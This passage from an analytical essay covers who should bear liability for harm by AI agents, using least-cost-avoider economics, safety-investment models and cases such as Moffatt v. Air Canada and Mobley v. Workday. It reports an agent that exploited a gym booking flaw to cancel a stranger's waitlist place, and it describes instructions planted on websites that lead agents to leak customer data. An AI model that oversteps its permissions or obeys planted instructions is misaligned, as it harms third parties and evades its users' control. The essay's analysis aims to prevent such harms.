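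But most deployers need records for other reasons. The travel company has to know what its agent booked so that it can issue refunds, answer clients and fix errors. Its ignorance also does less damage than a developer's. If it never discovers that its agent can open the whole customer database, its own travellers are at risk, whereas a developer that fails to look for a flaw may leave it in every agent built on the model. The travel company also has little to gain from hiding evidence, because no evidence can cost it more than $1 million.

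The argument is stronger for disclosure. If the travel company finds an instruction planted on a hotel's website, it can protect itself without telling other booking companies. A warning would help them, but it could also reveal that some of the travel company's own records had already leaked. Required logging and confidential incident reports would make it harder to hide evidence and easier to share warnings. They would cost the travel company much less than having someone approve every export, although a small company that ignored the requirement might not be caught until after a leak.

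## Which party can prevent harm most cheaply

Other parties besides the travel company could prevent a leak, though the calculations so far leave them out. The model's developer could train it to resist instructions planted on web pages, and the office manager could refuse to let the agent open records that a flight change doesn't need. If all three took every precaution they could, they might pay several times over to prevent the same leak.

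Economists often want the loss to fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The idea comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He argued in 1970 that accident law should do justice and also keep down the total cost of accidents, which includes the losses themselves, spending on prevention, and the cost of running courts and insurance. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in a survey of liability rules that this approach applies when any one of several parties could have prevented the accident alone. The court should then charge the loss to the one that could have done so most cheaply, even if that is the victim.

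The usual economic test for negligence comes from a 1947 case, in which the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost it less than the harm multiplied by the chance of that harm. A developer and a deployer can both fail this test over the same leak if each skipped a precaution that was worth its cost, whereas Calabresi's rule picks one of them. Calabresi and Hirschoff later built a test for strict liability on similar reasoning and argued that it was better than Hand's.

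### What each party can do

The operator of a website or booking system that an agent visits can often prevent harm, as can the developer, deployer and user. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), advises users to limit agents to low-risk tasks, not to give them broad access, and to review what they do. It advises organisations that build online services to scan their software for flaws and authenticate their users, because agents may find and exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale.

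| Party | Before the agent starts work | While it is working |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to resist planted instructions, test it, warn deployers about known weaknesses | Block known attacks, suspend accounts |
| Deployer | Limit the records and tools the agent can reach, test the whole agent | Require approval for risky actions, keep logs, stop the agent |
| User | Choose suitable tasks, set clear limits, refuse unnecessary access | Review actions, report odd behaviour |
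| Operator of an outside system | Check that each user may change a given record, repair flaws | Block suspicious requests, reverse unauthorised changes |

The cost of a precaution depends heavily on how many firms share the problem. Suppose 1,000 deployers build agents on one model. These figures are illustrative:

| Problem | Cost if the developer deals with it | Cost if deployers deal with it |
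|---|---|---|
| A fault in the model that affects all 1,000 deployers | $20 million, once | $150 million, or $150,000 each |
| Loose permissions at one deployer | $30,000 to find them, plus the deployer's $5,000 to fix them | $5,000 |

The developer is the least-cost avoider for the fault in the model because one repair protects everyone. If there were 133 deployers or fewer, it would be cheaper for each of them to guard against the fault separately. The developer can't make the same saving on loose permissions, because checking one firm's settings reveals little about another's. Searching all 1,000 firms would cost the developer $30 million before any fixes, whereas the firms could fix their own permissions for at most $5 million.

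Even the cheapest precaution is worthwhile only if it costs less than the harm it would prevent. The $20 million repair makes sense only if the fault would otherwise cause more than $20,000 of harm per deployer on average.

### What the parties can settle by contract

If the parties can bargain cheaply, it may not matter which of them the law makes liable. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. He has two steers, and a third would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If he is liable, he has to pay the farmer that $3. If he isn't, the farmer would offer him up to $3 not to keep the third steer, and he gives up that money by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so liability doesn't change the size of his herd, though it does change how much money each man ends up with.

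A developer and a deployer already have a contract, so they can make similar trades. If the law made the developer liable for every leak, the developer could offer the travel company a $6,000 discount for tightening its permissions, which would cost the developer much less than looking for the problem on its own. Suppose instead that the law made deployers liable, and that a fault in the model would cause $50,000 of expected harm at each of the 1,000 deployers. None of them would spend $150,000 to guard against it, but each would pay up to $50,000 more for a model without the fault. The developer could repair it for $20,000 per customer, so it would have a good reason to do so even though it wasn't liable.

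This works only if deployers know about the fault. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that, in a competitive market, customers who fully understand a product's risks will push firms to take the right amount of care under any liability rule, even one that never holds firms liable. Customers who cannot tell a safer product from a riskier one won't pay more for it, so firms have no reason to improve it unless the law makes them liable. A developer that publishes how often its model obeys planted instructions therefore helps the market correct for liability that falls on the wrong party.

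Bargaining also costs money. Coase lists the costs of finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up the contract and checking that people keep to it. The developer gains nothing from offering the $6,000 discount if the travel company takes it without changing its permissions, and checking could cost the developer the $30,000 it hoped to save. If lawyers charged $40,000 to negotiate a special contract, the two companies would not negotiate one to save $30,000. Many small deployers accept the developer's standard terms, including any caps and indemnities.

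The travellers cannot take part in this bargain, because they don't know which companies' agents will handle their passport numbers next year. Each also has too little at stake to justify negotiating a contract. With a 4 percent yearly chance of a leak that costs each of 20,000 travellers $500, each has an expected loss of $20 a year. The developer and deployer will therefore bargain only over losses that one of them expects to bear. If all 1,000 deployers had so little money that they bore only a tenth of the harm, they would together pay at most $5 million for a repair that costs $20 million and prevents $50 million of harm, so the developer would not make it. The law has to put the travellers' losses on one of the companies before the companies can bargain over who bears them.

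### Developers, deployers or both

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, calls the developer the least-cost avoider because developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety across customers through their prices. AI systems are also so opaque that other people struggle to detect or repair their defects. Herbosch uses "developer" to mean whoever makes the AI agent or system, which can include a deployer such as the travel company. The argument is therefore a good reason to hold makers liable rather than the office manager, but it does not show how to divide responsibility between the travel company and the company that trained its model.

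Herbosch also wants users to be accountable for risks they understand. A doctor who relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate should bear some responsibility, while a passenger in a self-driving car cannot be expected to judge the software. If developers had to pay for every misuse, they might withhold tools that are imperfect but useful.

Jack Solowey, writing in 2024 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that businesses using general AI models are often better placed to prevent harm than the models' providers. He was opposing a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. A stockbroker has a compliance team and knows which trades it is making, while a provider would have to guard against every possible violation by every customer. Solowey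 thinks even an amateur investor could usually get legal advice on one known activity for less than a provider would spend on such broad precautions.

That comparison is persuasive for the stockbroker but less so for the amateur, who may not realise there is anything to ask a lawyer about. It also concerns violations that depend on what the customer is doing. If a model misread decimal points in every broker's accounts, the provider could probably fix it more cheaply than all the brokers' compliance teams could together. Solowey concedes that naming one clearly liable party would make the legal system cheaper to run, but he thinks the worse incentives would outweigh the saving.

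Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying models may owe a share when their choices contribute to harm. On this view, a travel company that gives a flawed model far too much access could owe a share, though how large a share remains open.

These writers disagree partly because they have different accidents in mind. Herbosch's examples include medical tools and self-driving cars, where much depends on how the system was built, whereas Solowey's concern rules that apply to a particular business. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest looking to developers and deployers for unpredictable failures and to users for deliberate misuse, but they acknowledge that people will disagree about who could have prevented a given harm most cheaply. If a patient relies on false medical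 information from an AI system, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that distributed the answer could have labelled it, and the patient could have checked it.

Some philosophers object to this whole approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) points out that victims sue the person they believe injured them, not the person who could have reduced costs most cheaply. For example, a traveller whose passport number was leaked wants the company that leaked it to answer for the wrong. The entry therefore treats the economic analysis as more useful for reforming the law than for explaining how judges reason. The analysis is still relevant here because the question is which rules would prevent harm. But a rule that directs victims to sue a company they see as blameless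 may be hard to defend in court or in a legislature.

### Where the cheapest party is hard to identify

Hidden instructions are a difficult case because the weakness is in the model but the damage depends on the agent built around it. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports a warning that OpenClaw, free, open-source software for running an AI agent as a personal assistant, combines three sources of risk: access to private data, the ability to communicate with the outside world, and exposure to untrusted content. The developer can make the model less likely to obey hidden instructions, which helps every deployer. A deployer can remove one of the three sources of risk, for example by keeping customer records away from the part of the agent that reads web pages. Each precaution is still useful when the other is in place.

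The least-cost avoider may have too little money for liability to influence it. A deployer can fix its own agent's excessive permissions for $5,000. Suppose the fix would halve the yearly chance of a $10 million leak, from 4 to 2 percent. Under strict liability, the travel company, which has $1 million, would save $20,000 a year in expected payments, so it would tighten its permissions. The start-up, which has $200,000, would save only $4,000 a year and might do nothing, even though the fix would spare other people $200,000 a year in expected harm. It would then be worth having the developer spend $30,000 to find the problem and make the start-up fix it.

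The answer also changes if the loose permissions came from a template the developer supplied. A thousand firms may then have copied the same mistake, and the developer could protect future customers by changing one default.

Some faults in a model cause serious harm in only one industry. Suppose a model sometimes swaps family names and given names. This might be a minor nuisance for most of the 1,000 deployers but a serious problem for 40 travel companies, because airlines refuse to let their customers board. Those 40 could guard against the fault for $150,000 each, or $6 million in total, while repairing the model would cost $20 million. A software supplier might do it for even less by building one name check and selling it to all of them. The developer is therefore not the least-cost avoider in this case, even though the fault is in its model. It may still be the only party that can warn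 the travel companies before their customers are turned away.

A deployer that removes safeguards is usually the least-cost avoider. If it retrains a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests, it could have prevented the resulting harm by leaving the model alone. The developer may have no reliable way to build a safeguard that nobody can remove, so its only sure precaution may be to withhold the model, which would also deprive every honest user of it. Withholding the model could still be worthwhile if it made catastrophic attacks easy, especially since the people who strip its safeguards for that purpose are unlikely to be able to pay for the damage.

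Two firms' agents can also cause harm together when each works as its owner intended. Suppose the travel company's agent repeats a hotel booking whenever it gets no reply within a minute. The hotel's agent is slow to answer and treats each repeat as a new order, so a group of 12 ends up paying for 60 rooms. The travel company could limit repeats, or the hotel could reject duplicates. If the hotel deals with hundreds of travel companies, its fix is probably cheaper overall because it replaces a separate fix by each of them, just as a developer's repair can be cheaper than its customers' precautions. Two firms that trade regularly can settle this by contract. Owners whose agents meet once on the open internet have no such contract, so each may leave the precaution to the other.

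### The agent and the gym waiting list

In August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his AI agent to book a popular gym class. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes the incident in detail. Andrew was running OpenClaw on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on one waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had tested cancelling the first person's spot and that this had worked, so Andrew was now third.

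The gym's booking software checked whether a user was allowed to book or join a waiting list on someone else's behalf, but not whether they were allowed to cancel. The agent could therefore remove the stranger but could not put them back when Andrew told it to. Nobody appears to have told the stranger what happened. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, many people doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products.

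If the account is accurate, at least four parties could have prevented the harm. Andrew was the user, and he also did much of a deployer's job because he ran the agent himself. OpenClaw's makers designed the agent software, Anthropic developed the model, and another company supplied the booking system.

The booking company was probably the least-cost avoider for this flaw. It had already written the necessary check for two other functions, and adding it to cancellations would have stopped human cheats as well. But agents will encounter flaws on thousands of other sites, and a developer can train its model not to exploit any of them. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading labs usually refuse to behave this way. He has an interest in reassuring people, and he pointed out that nobody had specified which model Andrew used. If he is right,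 developers can already prevent many such cases.

How much Andrew could have done depends on the order of events, and reports disagree about that. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places the cancellation after he asked to move up the list, in which case he could have prevented it by not asking. The security researcher Florian Roth makes a similar criticism, arguing that the gym offered no legitimate way to do what Andrew wanted. But according to The Next Web, ABC reported that the agent cancelled the stranger's place before Andrew made any such request. In that case, he could have prevented it only with an earlier instruction. Graham Barlow, a journalist at TechRadar, now tells his agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Such instructions take almost no effort, but they work only if the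 model follows them.

### When both sides need to take care

Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the user's goal, the agent's autonomy and the missing check all contributed to the incident, and that good security should have guarded against all three. Many accidents have several causes like this, which is a serious objection to looking for a single least-cost avoider. Schäfer and Schönenberger limit Calabresi's rule to harms that one party can prevent alone. When the best result needs care from two parties, the aim is to minimise

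c(x) + c(y) + d(x, y)

Here x and y are the two parties' levels of care, c is what each spends on care, and d is the expected harm, which depends on both x and y. The formula is written for an injurer and a victim, but it applies equally well to a developer and a deployer.

Suppose 1,000 deployers use a model, and each causes $400,000 of expected harm a year through leaks. The developer could halve that harm by training the model better, which would cost $20 million a year, or $20,000 per deployer. Each deployer could also halve its own expected harm by tightening permissions, which would cost it $5,000 a year. If both the developer and the deployers act, the expected harm falls to $100,000 a year per deployer.

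| Who takes care | Cost of care per deployer | Expected harm per deployer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Developer only | $20,000 | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Deployer only | $5,000 | $200,000 | $205,000 |
| Both | $25,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 |

The deployer can prevent harm more cheaply than the developer, but if only the deployer acts, the total cost is $80,000 higher than if both do. Contracts could get both to act. A deployer that bore the whole loss would pay $20,000 more for a model that cut its expected payments by $100,000. A developer that bore the whole loss could make tighter permissions a condition of access, and even a $30,000 inspection would be worth paying for. But the deployer has to know that the model is safer and have enough money at stake to care, and the developer has to be willing to turn away customers that fail the inspection.

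Courts could also hold both parties responsible. If they split every loss in fixed shares, each party may take less care, because it bears only part of any loss it fails to prevent. A negligence rule avoids this problem in theory. If the developer has taken reasonable care and the deployer has not, the deployer must pay for the whole loss, and vice versa. Schäfer and Schönenberger conclude that both then have a reason to be careful, if courts set the right standard for each.

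That may be difficult in cases involving AI agents. Axios notes that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. A court can probably judge the travel company's permissions by ordinary computer-security practice, since businesses have long limited which employees can open which records. It has much less established practice to draw on when deciding how reliably a model should resist instructions hidden in a web page.

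## Economic models of safety spending by developers and deployers

A legislature might decide to regulate only deployers, because courts can judge the permissions a travel company gives its AI agent more easily than a model's resistance to hidden instructions. For example, it could require every AI booking agent to pass a security test before handling passport numbers. The developer might then spend less on safety, because its customers would have to make up the difference. Recent economic models reach different conclusions about whether this would happen.

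### How a weak duty on deployers can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, treat safety as a number that two companies raise in turn. The developer goes first and brings the AI model's safety up to b0. The deployer then adapts the AI model to its own use and can raise safety further, to b1. Customers pay more for a safer product, so total revenue is r times b1. The developer gets a share δ of it and the deployer gets the rest. Their profits are

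Developer: U_G = δ·r·b1 − c0·b0²

Deployer: U_D = (1 − δ)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

Here c0 and c1 measure how expensive safety is for each company. Because cost rises with the square of the improvement, an improvement twice as large costs four times as much, so it is cheaper for the two companies to share the work than for one to do it all.

Suppose r is 2, the companies split revenue equally, and c0 and c1 are both ½. The deployer earns 1 for each unit of safety it adds. Its first small improvements cost almost nothing, but each costs more than the last, and beyond one unit, further improvements cost the deployer more than it earns from them. So it adds 1, however safe the AI model already is. Each unit of safety the developer adds therefore raises final safety by one unit, and by the same calculation the developer also adds 1. Final safety is 2, and each company makes a profit of 1.5.

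Now suppose the law requires the deployer to bring the product's safety to at least 1.6, which is below its current level of 2. If the developer does no safety work, the deployer has to supply the whole 1.6 itself. That costs the deployer 1.28 and leaves it a profit of 0.32, which is still better than giving up the product. The developer receives 1.6 in revenue and spends nothing, so it earns more than the 1.5 it made before. It therefore stops its safety work, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

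Without the rule, the developer would not have benefited from leaving safety work to the deployer. The deployer would have added only 1 to an AI model with no safety work behind it, and the developer would have earned only 1. With the rule, the developer can count on the deployer to do the work. In this example, every floor between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. A floor below 1.5 changes nothing, because the developer would lose money by relying on it.

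Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak safety floor imposed only on the deployer will reduce safety. The range of such floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. They also simulated 49,686 cases in which the companies could spend on performance as well as safety. Safety again fell when the floor was slightly below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the deployer.

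Stricter floors work differently, as the same example shows:

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Deployer must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Deployer must reach 4 | 1.17 | 4 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 2 and deployer must reach 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If only the deployer has to reach a safety level of 4, the developer contributes just enough to keep the deployer from giving up, and takes all the profit. Adding a duty on the developer makes the product no safer here, but it divides the work evenly, which raises the companies' combined profit from 3.31 to 4. Both also earn more than they did with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that both companies can gain under any split that gives each some revenue, if the required minimums are slightly above what each would have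 chosen.

The companies need a law to reach these higher profits because the deployer would have reason to break a voluntary agreement. Suppose they agreed to contribute 2 each. Once the developer had contributed its 2, the deployer would make a profit of 2.5 by contributing only 1, compared with 2 if it kept the agreement, and the developer would be left with 1. The developer can foresee this, so it contributes only 1 in the first place. A legal duty makes the deployer's promise believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry.

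Even a modest duty on the developer can prevent the backfire. When the deployer must reach 1.6, requiring 0.5 from the developer is enough. The developer would earn only 1.475 by doing that minimum, so it goes back to contributing 1 and earning 1.5.

Weak rules may not backfire this badly in practice, because the example holds the revenue split fixed and the deployer has a lot to gain from changing it. If the developer's share fell to just under 40 percent, the developer would start investing again and safety would return to 2. The deployer would gain enough to compensate the developer for its smaller share. Renegotiation doesn't always help, though. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit, but safety still falls to a floor set 2 percent below the unregulated level.

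For a weak standard to backfire, customers must also be willing to pay for safety. The travel company's clients will pay more for an agent that books the right flights, but they have less reason to pay to protect other people's passport numbers. If nobody pays for a safeguard, companies don't provide it, and a minimum standard cannot make that worse. A weak standard is therefore more dangerous for faults that customers notice than for harm to third parties.

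Finally, the model examines minimum safety standards rather than damages. A deployer in the model must meet the standard or leave the market, whereas a deployer facing liability can choose to be careless and risk having to pay damages. The model also has no accidents or victims, and neither company's wealth affects the results. It is therefore more informative about licensing than about liability. The closest legal parallel is probably a negligence rule that requires little care from deployers. Many deployers would take exactly the care required, and a developer might rely on them to do so.

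### Why bargaining over fees could prevent the backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that serves several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains over a fee with each deployer separately. The deployers then choose their own safety spending and compete for customers. Only the deployers face penalties and lose reputation when accidents happen. The developer still has a reason to make its AI model safer, because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

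Both sides improve safety by collecting training examples. The developer's examples are less useful to any one deployer than the deployer's own, but they help every deployer at once. If the developer collects n examples and a deployer collects k, the deployer's effective total is

k + n^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each deployer has a target for this total and collects only as many examples as it needs to reach it.

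Suppose 40 deployers each have a target of 50 examples, ρ is ½, and each example costs $100. If the developer collects 100 examples, they replace 10 of each deployer's own, so each deployer collects 40. If the developer collects 400, they replace 20, and each deployer collects 30. The extra 300 examples cost the developer $30,000 and save the 40 deployers $40,000, so the industry would be $10,000 better off. But if the developer can bargain for only half of each deployer's saving, its fees rise by $20,000, which doesn't cover the extra cost, so it stops at 100.

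The deployers would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but each bargains alone, which Tsoy calls a collective-action problem. In the example, this wastes money but makes no agent less safe, because the deployers make up the shortfall themselves. Agents end up less safe only when the industry as a whole would do best if the developer exceeded the deployers' target. The developer also spends less when it charges by usage than by flat subscription, because usage fees discourage deployers from using the AI model and leave less profit to share.

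A weak floor on deployers does no harm in this model. They would have reached any floor below their target anyway. If the law requires 60 examples instead of 50, each deployer collects 50 of its own instead of 40, and the developer still collects 100. A floor on the developer doesn't reduce safety either. Requiring it to collect 400 examples would leave every agent as safe as before and save the industry $10,000.

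The two models disagree about whether a weak rule backfires because they make different assumptions about what happens when the developer cuts its safety spending. In Tsoy's model, deployers make up for any cut even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the developer no new opportunity to shift spending onto them. A cut also raises the deployers' costs, which lowers the fees they agree to pay the developer, so the developer shares the loss. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps half the revenue no matter how much the deployer has to spend. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and their lack of an explicit account of competition and bargaining.

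Which is closer to reality probably depends on the deployer. A large bank can negotiate its price and ask for a discount if the AI model needs a lot of extra work. The travel company probably pays the standard price, which doesn't fall when its safety costs rise. This makes the backfire more plausible for small deployers, although they could punish the developer by moving to a competitor. Laufer and colleagues don't model competition between developers. Tsoy sketches an extension with several developers, in which competition lowers fees but doesn't change how much anyone spends on safety.

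Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a safer firm takes business from its rivals. This may still be too little to protect the travellers. The paper's main welfare measure counts profits and customers' benefits from the product, but not the harm accidents do to people. Strict rules could also lead deployers to stop using AI or push the developer out of the market. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, so it leaves out catastrophes.

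### When developer liability only raises fees

In an extension of the model, Tsoy makes the developer pay for some of the accidents. Suppose a bank's agent causes an average of $100,000 a year in damages, and the bank pays all of it. If the law makes the developer pay half, the developer raises the bank's annual fee by $50,000. The bank's total costs and both companies' profits stay the same, and neither company has a new reason to spend money on safety.

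This is Coase's argument about the cattle-raiser and needs similar conditions. In this extension, the two companies bargain over the fee and the deployer's safety spending together, so the developer must be able to check what the deployer does.

The result also assumes that the law only divides the cost of harm that someone already pays for. This holds for the bank but not for the travel company, which expects to pay only $40,000 of the $400,000 in expected harm that it causes each year. If the developer had to cover the other $360,000, it would want a higher fee. But having an employee approve each export would cut the developer's expected payments to $90,000, so it could offer the travel company a discount of up to $270,000 for taking this precaution, which costs $150,000. Making the developer liable would therefore change how the agent runs as well as what it costs.

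But the developer would have to confirm that someone was looking at the exports. If it couldn't, it would have to charge the high fee to every deployer with few assets, including the careful ones. Many of these deployers would then switch to a downloadable model, and the travellers would be no safer.

Tsoy finds that new liability, as opposed to liability moved from one company to another, has two opposing effects on safety spending. It makes preventing accidents more valuable, but it also makes the business less profitable, so companies sell less and gain less from each improvement. The first effect is stronger if safety spending can prevent most of the newly covered accidents. Liability for leaks that tighter permissions would have stopped is therefore more likely to increase safety spending than liability for failures that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

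### When buyers cannot see how reliable an AI model is

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) examines a market in which buyers can't tell how accurate an AI system is. Its model uses damages instead of minimum safety standards. An operator, such as a doctor or an architect, decides whether to act on an AI system's advice and whether to pay to have it checked first.

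If the operator is liable for any harm, they check the system's advice whenever the check is worth its cost to society. But the developer does nothing to improve the system, because buyers can't see the improvement and won't pay for it. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve the system, but then the operator often has too little reason to check. If buyers can see how accurate the system is, operator liability gives both parties the right incentives.

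The better liability rule can change as the technology improves. In De Chiara and colleagues' numerical example, checking the system is worth the cost when it is reliable between about 14 and 89 percent of the time. Below that range the system isn't worth following, and above it the system is reliable enough to follow without checking. Operator liability does better in the lower part of the range, where checks matter most. From about 65 percent upwards, developer liability does better because the extra reliability it produces is worth more than the checks it discourages. These percentages depend on invented values for the harm and the cost of checking.

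They also consider making the developer liable only if the operator checked the advice. This can encourage both checking and investment, but it can also lead operators to check only to shift the blame. For example, a travel company might pay someone to click "approve" on every export and keep the records in case of a lawsuit.

De Chiara and colleagues assume that both parties can pay for all the harm, and accept that the best rule would change if either couldn't. They cite earlier research by Hay and Spier on ordinary products, which found that it may be desirable to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. This is similar to making the developer cover the travel company's $360,000 shortfall. But Hay and Spier assumed that users could see how much the manufacturer had invested in safety, and a small deployer often can't see what a developer has invested.

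### Why deployers check too little of their agents' work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, focus on deployers. They argue that as agents take over more work, people who can check that work will become the scarce resource. A company automates a task when an agent is cheaper than a worker, but it checks the result only when the check costs less than the company is willing to spend on it. The danger is that companies will automate tasks that are expensive to check and leave the results unchecked.

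In one model, the cost of a check is the checker's wage multiplied by the time before mistakes show up, divided by the checker's experience. A wrong flight date may show up within hours, while a flaw in a contract may stay hidden for years. A company willing to spend up to $50 on a check will pay for a $20 check of a booking but not a $200 check of a contract, though liability could raise that limit.

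A deployer does less checking when it bears a smaller share of the harm to society. It keeps checking until the cost of one more check equals its share of the harm that check would prevent. In a simple case where the cost of each further check rises steadily from zero and each prevents the same amount of harm, a deployer that bears a tenth of the harm does a tenth of the checking that would be best for society. A deployer that bears none of the harm does no checking and has an incentive to run as many agents as it can.

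So far this resembles Shavell's account of companies with too few assets. Catalini and colleagues add that one deployer's checks also help others by producing tools, precedents and knowledge about what goes wrong. Even a travel company that paid for every leak it caused would have too little reason to develop tests that its competitors could use. Careful deployers may also lose business to careless ones, because buyers struggle to tell verified work from unverified work that looks just as good.

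Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability, compulsory insurance and required audit trails, which they argue would make deployers willing to spend more on checking. They prove that a larger verification budget never reduces the share of work that companies can afford to check, but this follows almost directly from how they define that share. The paper only sketches its argument for the important claim, that liability would enlarge the budget, and leaves the full formal treatment to a later version. That claim is also unlikely to hold for a deployer that already stands to lose everything it owns.

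A larger safety budget may not be enough if there are too few people to hire who can check agents' work. Catalini and colleagues warn that agents are taking over the routine jobs in which people used to learn to check work by doing it. The travel company's best safeguard is an employee who notices that an export looks wrong, but someone who has never arranged a trip by hand may approve the export without hesitation.

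## Who pays for an agent's harm under present law

Few courts have ruled on harm caused by AI agents, so lawyers rely largely on cases about simpler systems. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights on that basis. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy, on another page of the same website, excluded trips already taken.

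Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada said it would comply.

Air Canada lost because of its own carelessness. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada made the negligence easy to prove by giving the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. A company that could show how it had tested its chatbot might have done better.

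The decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt was a customer who had relied on information that came directly from the airline. The travellers whose passport numbers leak from a booking agent are in a weaker position, because they may never have read anything the agent wrote.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a US case that began in 2023, concerns the company that supplied the AI. Workday sells staff-management software, including tools that screen job applicants. Derek Mobley and three other applicants allege that these tools discriminated against them. Employers switch on and configure the tools, so Workday resembles a developer and the employers resemble deployers, although Workday sells a finished product for one purpose, not a general AI model.

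In July 2024 the court dismissed the applicants' claims of intentional discrimination but let their claims of disparate impact proceed. Those claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, even if unintentionally. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that a supplier can be independently liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates. The applicants had alleged that the software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that the court noted their claim that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others.

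Li describes the court as treating the AI system as the employer's agent, but the alleged agent is Workday, a company that can defend a lawsuit and pay damages. A further ruling in June 2026 increased its exposure. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that under California's employment law Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable too. Applicants from other states can also use that law, because they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from California.

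No court has decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to go forward as a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her reasoning that all the applicants shared one central question, whether the system disadvantaged people over 40. She later rejected an argument that this part of federal age discrimination law does not cover job applicants, according to HR Dive. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break it up and to refuse the applicants' request for wider class actions. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

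Workday's latest filings show how hard it can be to prove that an AI system caused a loss. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the applicants who joined the collective action. Of the employers that the applicants named, 112 had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, and Workday says applicants reported the same rejections or silence from both groups. If the judge breaks up the collective, each applicant would have to sue separately, and few would have enough at stake to do so.

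### Suing the deployer

The agency argument in *Mobley* depends on discrimination laws that cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. The travellers have no equivalent law after a leak, so in most American states they would sue the travel company for negligence. They would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a loss the law compensates.

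Their best evidence of carelessness would probably be the agent's permissions, such as access to the whole customer database when it needed only one booking. The travel company would respond with evidence of its precautions. Lawyers at the firm Jones Walker advise companies to keep records of access controls, approval steps, testing and the agent's settings at the time of the incident (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*).

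Causation is harder to prove. A defendant in a negligence case normally pays only for harm of a kind it could have foreseen. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that neither the developer nor the user can predict which steps an agent will take. Courts could get round this by asking whether the general type of event was foreseeable. The travel company might not have foreseen the exact instruction that an attacker planted on a hotel's website, but it could have foreseen that planted instructions sometimes work. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but doubts that a court can use it to decide how to divide the blame between several parties.

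The biggest obstacle may be that the travellers' losses are purely financial, which American negligence law seldom compensates. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend a developer's duty to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. If courts extended deployers' duty in the same way, it might cover losses caused by an agent that stole card numbers, but probably not by one that emailed them to the wrong hotel by mistake.

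The travel company might also argue that the agent acted on its own. At least three states now restrict that argument:

| State | Who cannot use the argument | In which cases |
|---|---|---|
| California, since 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Civil lawsuits over harm it caused |
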